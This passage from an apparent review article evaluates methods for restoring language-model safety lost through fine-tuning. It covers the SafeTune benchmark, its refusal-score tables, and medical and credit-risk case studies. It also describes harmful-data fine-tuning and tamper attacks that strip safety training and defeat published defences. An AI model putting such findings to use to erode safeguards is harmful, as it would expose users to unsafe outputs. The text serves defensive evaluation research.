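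The study covered 21 models, five of which had extra defences and were released by the researchers who developed those defences. The defences largely failed. In the study's worst test, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. This result is a poor guide to how the same defences would perform under harmless fine-tuning, but it shows why one test at one setting is weak evidence of robustness.

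The same design would also suit repairs, with the goal reversed. Each method would get 40 trials, and its result would be the lowest unsafe rate among settings that lower the utility score by at most 10%. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the coding model scored 0.674 before repair, so the floor would be 0.607, and RESTA is above it at 0.616. On maths the floor would be 0.537, and RESTA falls short at 0.443. Testing RESTA at lower strengths would show whether it can stay above the maths floor and still remove most unsafe responses. EnchTable would need the same search, since its results depend heavily on β.

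Equal numbers of trials don't always mean equal effort. Forty trials can cover 40 values of one setting, but only about six values each of two settings. Running times differ even more. Ham and colleagues report that Safe LoRA takes 0.89 minutes to repair a fine-tuned model, while one training run with AsFT takes 203 minutes. In the time it takes to try one AsFT configuration, someone could try more than 200 thresholds for Safe LoRA. Researchers could reasonably equalise either trials or computing time, provided they state which.

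A longer search also gives a method more chances to score well by luck, as picking the lowest of 20 checkpoints did in the Safe LoRA retest. If measured unsafe rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, a method with 40 trials will seem to beat an identical one with 5 trials by about two points. To avoid this, researchers can choose the setting on one set of prompts, then retrain with a new random seed and report the result on another set.

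### Comparing curves instead of points

Even a fair search leaves the question of how much utility to give up for safety. Results at several strengths let readers decide that for themselves. In this invented example, a fine-tuned model has an unsafe rate of 40% and a utility score of 70%, and two repairs each run at five strengths:

| Strength | Method A, unsafe / utility | Method B, unsafe / utility |
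|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28% / 70% | 24% / 68% |
| 0.5 | 20% / 69% | 14% / 66% |
| 1 | 12% / 68% | 8% / 63% |
| 2 | 6% / 66% | 4% / 58% |
| 4 | 3% / 62% | 2% / 45% |

A paper that ran both methods at a strength of 1 would report unsafe rates of 12% for A and 8% for B, and B would look like the safer method. In fact B is safer in every row of the table. But a strength of 1 doesn't mean the same thing for both methods, and B gives up more utility each time. Sorting the same results by utility reverses the ranking:

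| Lowest utility the user accepts | Best unsafe rate, A | Best unsafe rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 12% | 24% |
| 66% | 6% | 14% |
| 62% | 3% | 8% |
| 58% | 3% | 4% |

A is now better in every row. Someone who would accept B's unsafe rate of 8% could use A at a strength of 2 and get an unsafe rate of 6% with three more points of utility.

Real curves are less regular and can cross. Huang and colleagues varied the share of weights that Antidote deletes from a model trained to classify sentiment. Raising the share from 1% to 15% lowered the unsafe rate from 73.6% to 58.9% and reduced accuracy by about four points. Raising it to 25% lowered the unsafe rate by only two more points and reduced accuracy by another eleven. Antidote would therefore look much worse in a comparison at 25% than in one at 15%.

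The points on a curve are also uncertain. In Ham and colleagues' search, Antidote did at least as well as Safe LoRA at any level of accuracy that both could reach. With 30% harmful data instead of 10%, Antidote's average unsafe rate was 45.4%, compared with 31.7% for Safe LoRA. But Antidote's results had a standard deviation of about 20 points across three random seeds, so either method could have come out ahead on a curve drawn from single runs.

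## SafeTune, a shared test of four kinds of intervention

Equal tuning makes methods easier to compare within a paper, but not across papers, because each team usually fine-tunes its own models, runs its own copies of the rival methods and scores the responses with its own choice of judge. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern. Its method, GuardSpace, restricts the LoRA update so that it barely changes a model's activations on harmful prompts. On Llama 2 models fine-tuned by the team with 10% harmful data, GuardSpace had an average unsafe rate of 2.4%, against 8.1% for AsFT, the safest rival. These results don't show whether the same ranking would hold for a different fine-tuned model.

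SafeTune is a software library that runs many of these methods through one test. Seth and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Lexsi Labs, released it in 2026.

SafeTuneBed (2025) was an earlier and smaller attempt. Hossain and colleagues used one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with seven fine-tuning datasets and three levels of harmful data (none, 5% and 30%). They discuss results for plain LoRA, Lisa and Vaccine, a defence that makes safety training harder to undo. The ranking of these methods changed with the data. After harmless fine-tuning, up to 39% of Lisa's responses to harmful prompts contained no refusal phrase, compared with 12% to 25% for the other two. With 30% harmful data, the rate on AdvBench peaked at 62% for plain LoRA and 49% for Lisa. The study included no inference-time methods.

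### From a logged recipe to a refusal score

SafeTune works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune an aligned model with a fixed, logged recipe. It trains rank-16 LoRA matrices in the attention layers for one pass over harmless data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.
2. Measure how far the model's refusal score has fallen, and record that loss with the model.
3. Apply a method from a registry of weight repair (26 entries), constrained fine-tuning (27), unlearning (6) and inference-time steering (19). The entries include variants, so there are fewer distinct methods.
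4. Score the result with the same prompts, judges and decoding settings as before.

Weight repair and unlearning can therefore start from the same damaged model. Constrained fine-tuning has to act during training, so SafeTune instead reruns the fine-tuning from the aligned model with the safeguard on, and compares the result with an unprotected run of the same number of steps.

The safety score is the plain average of refusal rates on seven sets of harmful prompts:

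refusal score = (1/7) Σ refusal rate on set b, summed over the seven sets

| Test set | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | HarmBench's own classifier |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 500 | WildGuard |
| AdvBench | 520 | Match with a stock refusal opening |
| SORRY-Bench | 450 | SORRY-Bench's own classifier |
| HEx-PHI | 200 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts | 655 | Llama-3.1-8B |
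| AILuminate | 1,290 | Llama-3.1-8B |

Each HEx-PHI prompt counts more than six times as much as an AILuminate prompt. The judges also measure different things. A harmful-content classifier may pass a response that changes the subject, but AdvBench's phrase match counts that response as a failure. This may partly explain why the medical Llama model's refusal rate was much lower on AdvBench than on HarmBench.

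OR-Bench also contains 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and SafeTune scores these separately. Including refusals of these prompts in the average would reward a model for over-refusing. The separate score is the right design, but the paper doesn't report it for any repaired model.

### Which intervention did best

The same fine-tuning recipe did very different amounts of damage. The table shows the change in refusal score, in percentage points. Dolly is the general instruction dataset, and a dash marks a combination that Seth and colleagues didn't run.

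| Model | Original score | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Code training removed most of the smaller Llama model's refusals but almost none of Qwen's, so a repair method tested only on Qwen coding models would have had almost no lost refusals to restore.

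Seth and colleagues then compare one method from each kind of intervention that changes the model's weights, using four of the 16 models. Task Arithmetic adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights. SafeGrad is a constrained fine-tuning method. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is an unlearning method that further trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely.

| Refusal score | Original | Fine-tuned | Task Arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
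|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Weight repair scored highest where fine-tuning had done little damage. Constrained fine-tuning scored highest on the legal model, and unlearning on the two coding models. Seth and colleagues take this to suggest that the choice of method should depend partly on how much safety a model has lost. They call the legal case moderate and the Llama-3.1-8B coding case severe, but the two models' refusal scores before repair differ by less than one point, so the amount of damage can't explain why SafeGrad scored highest on the legal model and NPO on the coding model.

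The ranking is also valid only if more refusals are always better. In nine of the twelve results, the repaired model refused more often than the original. That is an improvement if all the extra refusals are of harmful requests, but we can't tell without the over-refusal scores. Task Arithmetic came closest to restoring the original behaviour on both coding models. It recovered between 68% and 84% of the lost refusals on the three badly damaged models, and it takes seconds, while the other two kinds of method need further training.

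Task Arithmetic's score of 96.7% on the maths model is probably due to how Seth and colleagues built the safety vector. They gave the original instruction-tuned model extra preference training on HH-RLHF, then subtracted the original model from the result. The vector therefore adds caution that the original model never had. If fine-tuning has removed little caution, adding the vector makes the model much more cautious than the original.

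Complete task scores exist for only two Llama-3.1-8B settings, maths and legal. The constrained fine-tuning method was 8.9 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning on GSM8K and 10.1 points more accurate on professional law questions. Safe LoRA matched the gain in maths. These gains are measured against the plainly fine-tuned model, so they could mean that plain fine-tuning had made an already capable model worse at its own task. NPO's refusal scores were highest on the coding models, which lack a complete set of task scores, so NPO may have reduced their coding ability.

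### The medical assistant

Two case studies follow a model through the whole process. In the medical one, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B model on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations, then tried three weight repairs, each at its own calibrated setting. One was SafeMERGE (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to blend fine-tuned layers with safety-aligned ones only where the fine-tuned layers depart from safe behaviour. MedMCQA is a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

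| Medical model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task Arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

SafeMERGE did best overall, but it recovered only half of the lost refusals on HarmBench, where Task Arithmetic did equally well. Its lead on AdvBench is less certain. If that test used 200 prompts, as the rounding of the percentages suggests, the lead is 11 responses, less than twice the standard error.

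Strength mattered far more than the choice between those two methods. At full strength, Task Arithmetic cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Researchers who tested this baseline only at full strength would have concluded that it destroys the model.

The case also shows why someone should read the responses. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model repeated one sentence about regulations, neither helping nor refusing. The repaired model clearly refused.

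### The credit-risk assistant

The finance case combines weight repair with inference-time steering, which typically adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. The model was trained on 1,035 loan decisions. Seth and colleagues tested it on ordinary harmful requests and on prompts meant to elicit violations of fair-lending rules, such as justifying a decision by the applicant's sex or religion. The percentages they report for the fair-lending prompts all correspond to whole numbers out of 24.

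| Credit-risk model | Harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Answers using protected traits | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 0.524 |
| With weight repair | 93.5% | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0.616 |
| With repair and steering | 97.5% | 2 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 0.622 |

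General safety tests missed most of the problem. Refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell by only four points, while answers that relied on protected traits rose from 16 to 23.

Seth and colleagues give little evidence for their claim that steering closed the remaining gap. On the fair-lending prompts, steering added one refusal and removed two biased answers. The finished system still used protected traits in 20 of 24 answers, more than the original model did, so these results don't justify deploying it at a bank. Seth and colleagues also filtered the outputs but don't report the filter's effect separately.

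SafeTune's diagnostic tools pointed to damage in the model's later layers, but this didn't show where to repair it. Strong steering in those layers made the model much less useful, while gentler steering in the early layers worked better.

### Whether steering belongs in the same table

SafeTune includes steering methods but leaves them out of its weight-level comparisons. Seth and colleagues say this is because steering produces no repaired model and addresses a different deployment question. The exclusion makes sense for someone who has to hand over a file of weights, since steering has an effect only while particular software is running, and whoever receives the weights can run them without that software.

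A company that runs its own medical assistant can use either weight repair or steering, and needs to know which works better. Its users see only the answers, which SafeTune can score for both methods with the same prompts and judges. The finance results already list both in one table. SafeTune also compares constrained fine-tuning with weight repair, although those two methods have different requirements as well. Rows should be labeled with the access each method needs, because leaving some methods out hides the comparison this company needs.

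It would be better to compare deployed systems, meaning the weights together with the system prompt and any steering, decoding rule or filter. Evaluators would measure the unsafe rate, utility score and over-refusal of the whole system. They would also report what access it requires and how much compute time it takes, listing preparation separately from the time added to each request. SafeMERGE, for example, needed 4.3 seconds of one-time preparation. SafeDecoding added 3% to 7% to the time per token in its original tests, so a service that uses 100 GPU-hours a day would need three to seven more every day.

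This approach also makes combinations easier to judge. The finance study needed to test four systems: the fine-tuned model alone, with repair, with steering, and with both. It reports no result for steering alone, so we can't tell whether the weight repair was necessary. If a maker plans to publish a model, the relevant test is of the weights alone, because the maker can't control what other people run with them.

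### Whether the baselines are the original methods

A shared library has to reimplement other people's methods, and a small change can make a good method perform poorly. Seth and colleagues checked their versions against the original descriptions and any released code, and they list known deviations in the code repository. Most papers do less, but checking the code doesn't show that these versions reproduce the original results.

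One reason for doubt is that SafeTune may not have tested RESTA with its original safety vector. RESTA's designers got that vector from harmful fine-tuning, but SafeTune describes weight repair as using its own vector, from the extra preference training. If SafeTune's version of RESTA also uses this vector, its poor medical result is weak evidence about the original method, especially since Li and colleagues found that the quality of the vector mattered more than the rule for adding it.

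The timing of a method can also differ from its original design. Vaccine and TAR were designed to protect a model before anyone fine-tunes it, but SafeTune lists both as constrained fine-tuning, and its sample code for Vaccine trains on the user's data. On other model families, seven methods in this group, including TAR and AsFT, barely improved on unprotected training and left refusal scores at or below 22%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, AsFT cut the average unsafe rate from 40.5% to 8.1%. The models, data and settings all differed, so AsFT may transfer badly, but a faulty or poorly tuned version would produce the same result.

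When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless maths data, plain LoRA and Safe LoRA both had an unsafe rate of 8.8% and an accuracy of 24.6%. Because the scores are identical, the Safe LoRA baseline probably changed no layers in that run.

The safest check is to run the original authors' model through the shared test. TamperBench did this with five defended models and also reimplemented seven defences, with two defences in both groups. One of these, CRL, gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks in either version, so the reimplementation probably didn't cause its failure. Where no original model exists, a reimplementation should first reproduce a published result. A reimplementation of RESTA, for instance, should cut the unsafe rate of the original Llama 2 LoRA models from about 19% to 5%.

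### How far the results reach

SafeTune's shared starting models all come from one recipe and one random seed. The recipe stops after one pass over the data. In the Safe LoRA retest by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, unsafe rates generally fell after the second pass, so SafeTune may show more damage than a finished model would have. SafeTune always picks the most likely token, which removes the randomness in generation but not in training. Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point range between identical runs, which is larger than NPO's lead over SafeGrad on the Llama-3.1-8B coding model.

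Public models may also behave differently. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that fine-tuning changed their safety unpredictably. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their advice may not apply to a downloaded model with no record of its training. Lexsi Labs had not yet released the starting models when the paper appeared, but other researchers will be able to use the same ones once it does.

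A refusal score also covers only part of safety. A model could refuse every prompt in all seven sets and still make biased loan decisions or give wrong medical advice. SafeTune's study left out instructions hidden in documents and attacks spread over several messages.

Lexsi Labs has a commercial interest in SafeTune, which is free for research but requires a paid licence for commercial use. The registry also includes a weight-repair method that two of SafeTune's authors helped develop. The paper doesn't promote that method or name an overall winner, which reduces the risk of bias, but nobody outside the company has repeated the comparisons.
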